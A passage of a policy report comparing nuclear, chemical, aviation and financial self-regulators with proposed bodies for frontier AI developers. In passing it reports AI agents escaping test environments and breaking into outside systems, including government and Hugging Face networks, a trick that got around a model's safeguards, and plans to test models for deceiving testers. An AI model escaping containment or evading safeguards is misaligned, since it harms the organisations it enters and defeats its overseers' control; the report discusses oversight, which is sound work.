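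In October 2011 WANO's members agreed that reviews would take place every four years, with a follow-up in between, and would cover emergency preparedness and important aspects of design. They also decided to review the headquarters of the companies that own the plants, because executives there control the budget for safety work. WANO later introduced overall grades. These reforms made it more like INPO, but it still relies on national regulators to close an unsafe plant.

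Politics can also interfere with sharing. INPO says increasingly complex American export controls have recently reduced what it can pass on to WANO. An association of both American and Chinese AI developers would probably face stricter limits, since the two governments regard much of the technology as strategic.

### Responsible Care

Jennifer Nash has observed that trade associations have mainly adopted environmental codes in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The American chemical industry was in that position after Bhopal. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies.

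The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. They had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

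Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require an outside check. It could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because American competition law limits how far companies can punish one another. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether this gentle pressure worked. They used the federal register of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, which gave them data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated the emissions to be expected from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. In simplified form, their measure was:

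relative emissions = toxicity-weighted emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive result was dirtier than similar plants. King and Lenox could then see whether members' plants became cleaner faster than non-members' plants.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so their results are better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half during those years, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions that had little to do with the programme.

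Companies that join such a programme may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for circumstances that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join Responsible Care, but would not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. This reasoning fails if a cleaner process developed at one plant also makes it cheaper to clean up another.

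A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Emissions across the whole sample were falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

The results for accidents were very different. A companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Comparing members with similar non-members lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller effect avoided about $180 million in losses a year.

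One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, whereas slow pollution mostly harms other people and attracts little attention. If so, advice from other companies helps a company solve a problem it already wants to solve, but won't make it pay to solve someone else's. An association of AI developers might similarly be better at preventing model theft, which directly hurts the owner, than at preventing break-ins at outside organisations.

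### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care lacked outside checks, which was an obvious weakness. By 2002 the industry was answering its critics by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 all Responsible Care members had to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

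Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. The studies could have missed a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare.

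Certification may have achieved so little because the auditors examined management systems, and a company can thoroughly document its meetings on pollution without reducing pollution. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has the same limitation. Outside audits make an association's rules more effective only if the rules require something that affects safety and failing the audit is worse for the company than fixing the problem.

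### The conditions for effective peer pressure

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later concluded that effective programmes evaluate members impartially, have a way to revise their rules, and rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The nuclear and chemical associations suggest a few more conditions.

| Condition | INPO | WANO | Responsible Care |
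|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong, though governments react differently | Strong, but publicity can repair it |
| Few members | 22 utilities | More than 100 operators | About 180 companies around 2000 |
| Measurable performance | Grades, output, unplanned shutdowns | Similar measures; grades came later | Emissions data existed, but the codes set no targets |
| Penalty for leaving | Trouble with the insurer and regulator | Loss of help and standing | Small; most chemical firms never joined |
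| Credible regulator | NRC | Depends on the country | Government regulated pollution but did not enforce the codes |

A shared reputation is not enough to make an industry discipline its weakest members. Chemical companies had one and still let theirs carry on. King and Lenox explain that the chemical makers were protecting their image, which a trade association can improve by advertising as well as by reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities had fewer alternatives to improving safety, because no publicity campaign could have made up for another meltdown.

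According to King and Lenox, Rees noted that nuclear utilities had a further advantage because regulation limited competition between them. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so an accident at one did not send its customers to another. This seems discouraging for AI, although aviation shows that fierce competitors can cooperate on safety too.

In 1997 airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looks for signs of danger in flight data and reports before they lead to accidents (*Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*). The group aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent within ten years. The risk fell by slightly more than that, although newer aircraft and stricter rules also contributed. Airlines can share data through an independent organisation that removes their names,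 so competitors learn about a dangerous approach to an airport without learning which airline nearly had an accident there. This anonymity encourages every airline to report. At INPO, by contrast, members' chief executives know which plants are doing badly, which puts more pressure on the worst performers.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. It argues that voluntary initiatives can play an important part because frontier developers have the expertise and resources that safety work needs. Five of its recommendations are for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, to which several leading developers belong, and two are for national regulators. Trager also led the proposal to certify countries, so he evidently does not regard voluntary groups as a substitute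 for government.

### Whether one developer's incident hurts the others

The incidents of July 2026 harmed more than one company's reputation. An OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's systems, but Australia's planned law will also cover OpenAI's rivals. In that sense, AI developers already face the consequences of each other's failures.

But an incident can also help a developer's competitors. A bank that loses confidence in one company's agents can often switch to a competitor's, and the competitor may advertise its better record. Developers will therefore have more reason to cooperate against a disaster that would bring severe restrictions on all of them than to tell one another about minor failures. Yet it is the minor failures that give warning, as the stuck valve in Ohio did. An AI association could follow the airlines and circulate the technical details of a containment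 failure without naming the company.

The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, fewer than belong to INPO. They know their main competitors, and their chief executives could meet in one room. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists a small industry, an obvious danger and the prospect of government action among the factors that make self-governance more likely to begin. All three now apply to AI, though they help explain why companies start an association rather than whether it works.

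Newcomers could weaken an AI association, because a new AI company can approach the frontier within a few years, whereas nobody can build a nuclear power station quickly or in secret. INPO has begun to recruit early. TerraPower, which is developing a new type of reactor, joined in July 2026, the first company of its kind to do so, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). An AI association should likewise admit companies before they have a frontier model, while they are still building their test environments.

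### Whether anyone can grade AI safety

INPO's grades rest on decades of experience with similar machines. Frontier models are all different, and nobody can confidently estimate the chance that one will act outside its developer's control. An overall grade for "AI safety" would therefore suggest that the reviewers knew much more than they did.

They could grade narrower things, such as how well a developer contains its models and responds when containment fails. One useful measure would be how many days a developer takes to discover a model's first unauthorised access to an outside system, and both OpenAI and Anthropic would have scored badly on it in July.

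However, a ranking based only on reported incidents would penalise the companies that searched hardest for them. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its old test runs, and a company that didn't search would have reported none. King and Lenox recognised that members of Responsible Care may likewise have looked dirtier in the data partly because they reported emissions more accurately.

One possible solution is a drill modeled on INPO's simulated emergencies. Reviewers could run a harmless program that behaves like a model escaping its test environment, and measure how long the staff take to notice it, stop it and identify whom to warn. A developer could not improve its result by leaving incidents out of its records. The drill, like the test of whether an environment is sealed, would need repeating for each generation of models.

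### Whether trade secrets allow peer review

An engineer from one power station can learn a lot about another without taking its customers, but an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Google DeepMind could come back with ideas worth billions of dollars. Even if the engineer kept every promise of confidentiality, Google DeepMind might suspect a leak the next time OpenAI released something similar to its own work.

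The association could reduce the risk by having reviewers judge containment without seeing the model's parameters or the details of its training. It could also give the most sensitive work to its own permanent staff and forbid them to join a developer for some time afterwards. Relying on permanent staff would lose part of what makes INPO useful, since fewer engineers would take good practices back to their own companies.

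Competition law would be a bigger obstacle to joint decisions about products than to sharing technical warnings. If developers privately agreed to delay their next models, it could be very hard to tell whether they were acting for safety or to reduce competition.

People outside the nuclear industry cannot see INPO's grades for individual plants, but they can read the NRC's published findings. If an AI association kept its reviews private in a country without such a regulator, outsiders would have no way to judge whether the system worked. The association could reasonably keep reviewers' conversations confidential, but it should publish whether each company passed its drills and require members to inform anyone whose systems their models had entered.

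### Whether an insurer could play the same part

An insurance fund owned by the developers could give them a financial interest in each other's safety. Suppose ten developers each paid $20 million a year into a fund that, like NEIL, could demand ten times that amount from each member after a large loss. The fund could raise $2 billion from its members, and each company would have $200 million at stake in the conduct of the others. Each company would have a good reason to want strict reviews and to insist that the fund use them to set premiums.

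NEIL mainly covers damage to the utilities' own property, which they would want to insure in any case. When an AI agent breaks into another company, the victim suffers the initial loss, and the developer needs insurance only if a court might make it pay. Clear liability for the actions of AI agents would therefore have to come first. Reddy's essay on insurance for AI describes another difficulty, which the nuclear industry also faced. Once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, further safety measures do not reduce what it expects to pay. A fund could still encourage developers to prevent moderate losses, which are more likely than a catastrophe and from which insurers would learn how to price the risk.

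The fund could also make leaving the association expensive. A developer that lost its membership might lose its insurance, and a hospital or bank could then refuse to buy from it. The richest developers could still operate without insurance.

INPO's remaining advantage, and the hardest to reproduce, is that the NRC could already license and close reactors when the utilities founded INPO. No American agency has comparable power over frontier AI developers. If an AI association found a dangerous practice at a member company, as INPO did at Peach Bottom, and the company ignored it, the association would have no such regulator to turn to.

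Countries that do create a regulator could use an association's work. The NRC recognizes the value of the industry's training accreditation and sends observers to check the process. Australia's regulator could similarly count a passed containment drill as part of the evidence that a developer complies with the law. It would have good reason to keep the right to run the drill itself, because certification under Responsible Care had disappointing results.

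## A self-regulator for frontier AI companies

Frontier developers already have an association, but it cannot inspect, grade or suspend its members as INPO can. In 2026 some of those members backed a stronger body, modelled on the regulator of American stockbrokers. That regulator is powerful because firms must join it by law and a federal agency supervises it. The first plan for an AI version also relied on the government, but by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go ahead on their own.

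### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to TechCentral, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the forum in July 2026, though this claim leaves out Chinese developers.

The Forum publishes guidance on subjects such as writing a safety framework and testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also helped create a fund, initially worth more than $10 million, for safety research outside the companies. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attacks on those models, and new capabilities that could be dangerous. A company that discovers a way around its own model's safeguards can therefore warn its competitors, whose models often have the same weakness.

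The Forum cannot make a member report anything, open its test environments or delay a model. Members can share only problems they have recognised. OpenAI missed its own early warnings before the July attack, so an agreement to share information would probably not have helped. A warning shared only among members would also not have reached Hugging Face, which was not a member.

### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

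The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses the right to do business, whereas a developer that left the Frontier Model Forum could carry on as before.

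Members pay fees based on their income, staff and trading. FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest firms every year. If they find a serious violation, FINRA can bring a case before a panel, usually one of its own hearing officers and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine in its history, for misleading customers and for breakdowns that locked them out of their accounts.

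The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an investment-advice business over which they had no authority. An AI body with authority only over models that developers intend to sell would have a similar gap in its oversight of models they keep for internal use.

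### The Alpine case

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, has challenged FINRA's authority in court. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled for mistreating customers, including by charging them a $5,000 monthly account fee. Alpine appealed within FINRA. The next year FINRA accused the firm of still breaking the rules and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that the US Constitution does not allow a private organisation to wield this kind of government power over private companies.

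A federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed with Alpine in November 2024. It found that Alpine would probably win its argument about expulsion, and barred FINRA from expelling the firm under the faster procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Otherwise Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC could overturn the expulsion. The court let FINRA continue its case against the firm and did not rule that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the ruling in force and returned the rest of the challenge to the lower court.

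A developer can leave a voluntary AI association and still sell its models, so the association's decisions do not need government review. If the law required developers to have the association's approval to do business, a government agency would probably have to review a refusal before it took effect. The SEC can take more than a year to decide an appeal, and by then a developer may have replaced the model twice. Any law that gave an AI self-regulator this power should therefore name an agency that can confirm or overturn its decisions within days.

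### The Hassabis plan

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published the best-known proposal for an AI version of FINRA on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests that the United States establish a standards body as a self-regulatory organisation or a public-private partnership under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be enough to attract leading experts and pay for computing power.

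The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral said it would have an independent majority, but Hassabis does not promise one in his text.

The new body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer had published its parameters. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. Using benchmarks avoids the weakness of counting training operations, but someone has to test a model before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

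The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers. They would also look for signs that a model was deceiving its testers or trying to get around its safeguards, and check whether people could read its reasoning. The organisation would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. It would update the tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that developers could not train a model to pass them.

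At first, developers would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Within a day, the chief executives of competitors Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan, TechCentral reported. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year and told Axios that a more systematic approach was needed (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

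### One model under the plan

If a model scores above the thresholds and its developer plans to release it on 1 June, the developer could hand it over on 2 May. But it could also wait until 25 May and still comply, because Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". A useful rule would set a minimum period.

Specialists spend the first two weeks measuring what Heron can do, with its safeguards switched off where possible. A national laboratory checks whether Heron could help someone make a biological weapon. In the third week the testers find that Heron can break into a well-defended company network, and that any customer can get it to do so with a simple trick. They tell the developer, which changes the safeguards and returns the model for another test. The trick no longer works, but the testers have only four days left to find others.

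During the voluntary stage, the developer could release Heron on 1 June even if the testers were still worried. The testers could publish their concerns if the agreement allowed it, and customers might hesitate. Once the tests became compulsory, the developer could not deploy Heron in the United States until the model passed, but could still sell it in Europe or Asia unless governments there adopted the same rule.

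Heron passes, and in August a customer finds a new way around its safeguards. The developer can correct the copies on its own computers within hours. If it had published the model's parameters, people could keep using the uncorrected version indefinitely, so the testers would have to be much more certain before approving an open-weight release.

If eight developers each submitted four models a year for 30 days of testing per model, the testers would be examining between two and three models at a time on average. This seems manageable for a well-funded organisation, but developers tend to release competing models within weeks of one another, so testers might face six at once.

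The plan's weakness is that testing begins shortly before release, so OpenAI would not have had to submit the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. Hassabis recommends that developers maintain strong internal cybersecurity but would not require it. His tests would be more useful against misuse by customers than against accidents like the one that same week.

### Amodei's federal agency

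Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported the general aim but wanted a different institution. In a June essay, he proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral.

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must approve the design. An AI agency that worked the same way could demand evidence from developers and refuse to let them release a model. If Congress gave it the authority, it could also inspect models under development, which Hassabis's body would not routinely do. It would not depend on the companies for money, and it would avoid the constitutional objection in the Alpine case because a public agency would be using the government's power.

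An agency would still need expertise that the companies have. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, so a public regulator doesn't guarantee an independent examination. An agency might also be slow to hire specialists on government salaries. The political obstacle is greater, because only Congress could create the agency. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

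The dispute over Anthropic's models that month explains why its competitors were also interested in formal rules. Researchers at Amazon found that they could get around a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 by asking it to read some software and fix the flaws. Days after the launch, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, under export controls. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide for two weeks. It complained that the negotiations had followed no established procedure and argued that less capable competing models could do the same things.

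Published tests would have given both sides a shared basis for their arguments. But neither Hassabis's body nor Amodei's agency would by itself remove the government's export powers. A law creating either one should specify what happens to those powers once a model passes the tests. Otherwise, developers would submit to the tests and still risk another sudden ban.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

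Hassabis's plan reached the White House quickly. By 17 July, officials were considering a proposal based on FINRA that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Stan reported that officials drafted an executive order but that it did not win enough support within the administration.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the order stalled because of their opposition. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved, which gave the opponents considerable power. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination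 on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on one, in a statement carried by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis had also publicly linked his July plan to Amodei's essay. Most other details come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information later that month for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

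These people said the three companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would operate without government supervision, though some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists its proposed tasks:

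- supporting outside organisations that test models before release;
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- defining what the developers' voluntary safety promises require in practice;
- setting the qualifications for independent auditors.

The tasks are modest but useful. For example, the Seoul commitments let each company decide what counted as an intolerable risk, and SAFA could write a common definition. Its reporting guidelines could also define when a developer counts as having discovered an incident.

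The companies had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests them, but some members of the working group thought it had too few resources. If SAFA duplicated CAISI's tests, it might mainly move scarce specialists from government to industry. SAFA would be more useful if it examined how developers contain their models during training and testing, which a test just before release cannot reveal.

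Membership was also undecided. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably not be part of the first round of evaluations, but that SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how SAFA could apply its standards to a company that had never joined.

Those under consideration for chief executive included Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the White House science office under Joe Biden. The former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice was under consideration for chair. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already advised CAISI and sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which illustrates how hard it is to find experts on frontier models who have no connection with a developer. The companies had not approached everyone on the list.

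By early December 2026 the companies had apparently not launched SAFA, though their reported deadline had not passed. They had not published a charter, a membership agreement or penalties for breaking the rules, so for now comparing SAFA with FINRA mostly shows what SAFA lacks.

### The White House Accord

While SAFA was still being formed, the US government adopted a weaker arrangement that Meta and Nvidia were willing to accept. On 29 September 2026 the two companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by its board. Donald Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

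Under the accord, each company builds its own controls, hires its own auditor and asks its own board to check the result, so Zuckerberg and Huang could sign it without contradicting their objections to a common regulator. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to deal with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He led the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the FINRA model well. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the defence department.

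The task force first met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027. It commissioned a study of risks to computer security, biosecurity and control over models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). CNA reported that Michael would run a committee on incident reports, Kupor one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would oversee the accord.

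Before the meeting, the leaders had warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. But they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. SpaceX represented xAI, which it owns. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates:

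| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced how it will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim) |

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This applies directly to what happened in July, and it also covers models that a company doesn't plan to release. The timetable also improves on the Paris Call, because outsiders can ask each company in January who its auditor is.

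SAFA is supposed to set the qualifications for auditing frontier developers, but it will probably not have done so before the companies must hire their auditors. Six auditors might therefore each examine something different. The task force could reduce this problem by publishing a short list of questions for all of them, such as whether an alarm goes off when a model reaches an outside system.

A company that misses a deadline faces no specific penalty. Clayton has said that the FTC or the justice department would deal with wrongdoing, but both can only enforce existing law. The FTC has penalised companies for deceiving consumers by breaking public promises about privacy. It could try something similar against a developer that advertised an independent audit but never had one. Acting against a company that had a superficial audit would be harder, because the accord does not define an adequate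 audit.

The institutions and proposals differ mainly in who has to take part and who can act against a developer that refuses:

| Institution | Who takes part | Supervisor | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers that choose to join | Its members | At most, loss of membership |
| FINRA | Almost all firms that trade securities for the public | SEC | Fine, suspension or expulsion |
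| Hassabis's body | Volunteers at first, then anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Federal government | Exclusion from the US market, once the tests are compulsory |
| Amodei's agency | Frontier developers covered by the law | Congress and the courts | Agency blocks the model |
| SAFA, as reported | Undecided | None outside the industry | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | White House task force | No specific penalty |

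### Can companies judge themselves?

Critics of self-regulation often compare it with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage investments the banks had created, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Three former government and policy specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations see the same danger in an AI body funded by the companies it evaluates. They say that even FINRA, whose public governors must outnumber those from the industry, faces concerns that its board may drift from the public interest.

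Under the proposed solution, only neutral funds would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the industry would pay for shared testing equipment. This would keep companies from influencing the standards through their financial contributions, but they would still supply much of the technical advice. The plan also requires steady funding from a government or foundation, and none has offered it.

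How companies pay may matter more than whether they pay. A credit-rating agency could lose a customer by giving a bad rating. But a FINRA member owes the same fees whatever the examiners find, and cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. SAFA could copy FINRA by charging a fixed annual fee and assigning auditors itself. The accord is closer to the credit-rating model, because each company chooses its own auditor and can presumably replace it.

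Outside evaluators currently get access to a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. That access would let them notice dangerous experiments long before a release, but Anthropic could later withdraw it. If SAFA made such access a condition of membership, a company could not end it without publicly leaving SAFA.

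Defenders of self-regulation reply that the industry employs most of the people who understand frontier models and can begin before Congress acts. Both points are true, and the nuclear industry's INPO shows that companies can judge one another strictly. But a regulator backs INPO, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary rules alone would work. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said in TechCentral's account of the plan.

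### Can standards shut out rivals?

In 1980 an American association that writes fire-safety standards was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes paid for 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a steel-pipe company was not exempt from competition law just because it was trying to influence a standard that governments often adopted.

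AI companies would have similar temptations. Three large developers could write standards that suited models running on their own computers but that no open-weight model could meet, such as a requirement to correct every serious weakness after release. A rule requiring a large safety department would favour companies that already had one.

Hassabis's board would include open-source representatives, and his exemption for less capable models would protect most small companies, though not one whose model reaches the frontier. SAFA could charge such a company fees based on its income, as FINRA does, and give it technical help. It could also specify a result, such as an environment from which a model cannot reach outside systems, and let the developer choose the method.

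Treating open-weight models differently can still be fair, because their developers cannot recall them. The self-regulator should judge every model by how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed and how likely they are to fail. An open-weight model that could not help someone make a biological weapon even without safeguards should pass, while a closed model with weak safeguards might not. Publishing the tests and the reasons for a refusal would help outsiders tell whether a decision was about safety or competition.

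The reported plan to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round could make matters worse. These companies would avoid the early costs but might later find that their competitors had already written the rules. SAFA should therefore give them a say in drafting any standard that could apply to them, even if they are not ready to join.

### Competition law

US law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, but sharing a warning about an attack rarely does this. The FTC and the justice department, which both enforce competition law, said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about computer threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies would need to leave out prices, release dates and research plans, but a report on how a model escaped needs none of them.

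An agreement to slow down is much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would encourage cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are for Congress to make. Developers that agreed to delay their next models would face a similar difficulty, even if their fears were sincere.

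European law has comparable limits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The carmakers used technical meetings to limit an improvement that would have helped the public, which is a good reason for outsiders to attend similar meetings between AI developers.

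AI companies can cooperate legally in several ways. A company can make a promise by itself and invite others to copy it, as Anthropic did with access for evaluators. An association can set a common safety test and let each developer decide when to submit a model. The test may delay some releases, but the companies have not agreed on a release date or a limit on development. Certification by independent experts would carry less legal risk than a vote by competitors.

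Government supervision would provide stronger protection from competition law. The Supreme Court has held that competition law sometimes does not apply when the SEC closely regulates the same conduct, and an AI law could include a similar exception. The Defense Production Act might be a faster route. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Officials must oversee the companies' meetings, and participants gain a defence against competition lawsuits. But using the Act would make a global safety measure look like part of American military policy.

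SAFA would have neither protection if it operated without the government. It could still share warnings and certify auditors, but coordinating a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested, would be legally dangerous. Dropping federal supervision therefore removed one of the plan's most ambitious functions as well as its means of enforcement.

### What would make an American body global

A self-regulator in the United States could cover several leading developers at once and influence companies that want to sell there, which would give it international reach without an international membership. Hassabis hopes it would encourage other countries to agree on shared standards. But the Council on Foreign Relations specialists expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept the judgment of an American organisation funded by American companies.

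Aviation offers a more international model. The International Air Transport Association, to which most large airlines belong, introduced a common safety audit in 2003 and later made passing it a condition of membership. Non-members can take the audit too, and passing has commercial value because airlines use the results when deciding whether to sell seats on one another's flights. An AI association could similarly certify auditors in several countries and let any developer, member or not, request an audit. Banks and cloud companies could then ask for the result before using a model.

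For this to work, foreign developers would need the same voting rights as American ones. Some public governors should come from countries without a frontier developer, because those countries also suffer when models escape. The association should send incident reports directly to the authorities in any country where harm occurs. Under the American task force's reporting system, a developer would notify the US government, which might not inform Australia.

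Secrecy could prevent much of this. A body that tested every leading model before release would know about weaknesses that governments would want to classify and spies would try to steal. If American officials classified the results, foreign members would pay for tests whose findings they could not read. The association could keep detailed results on dangerous capabilities within national agencies and share only its methods, its containment standards and whether each model passed. That would be enough for most regulators, though they would have to trust the agency that ran the test.

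One government's supervision of an international body can also last longer than its partners expect. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, began in California in 1998 under an agreement with the US Commerce Department. Other governments objected to American supervision, but the United States did not give it up until 2016. An AI association that begins under federal supervision should set a date for reviewing that arrangement and opening it to other countries.

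Britain may provide an early opportunity. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to outline his ideas for a coalition of regulators at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended King Charles's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI. The principles call on developers and companies deploying AI to share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but The National notes that they are not meant to shape future regulation. Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August to spend more time on policy, was their most prominent supporter in the industry. A more practical step would be for Britain, Australia and the European Union to agree on what they would accept from an auditor before the American companies decide this among themselves.

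## Countries and companies that stay outside

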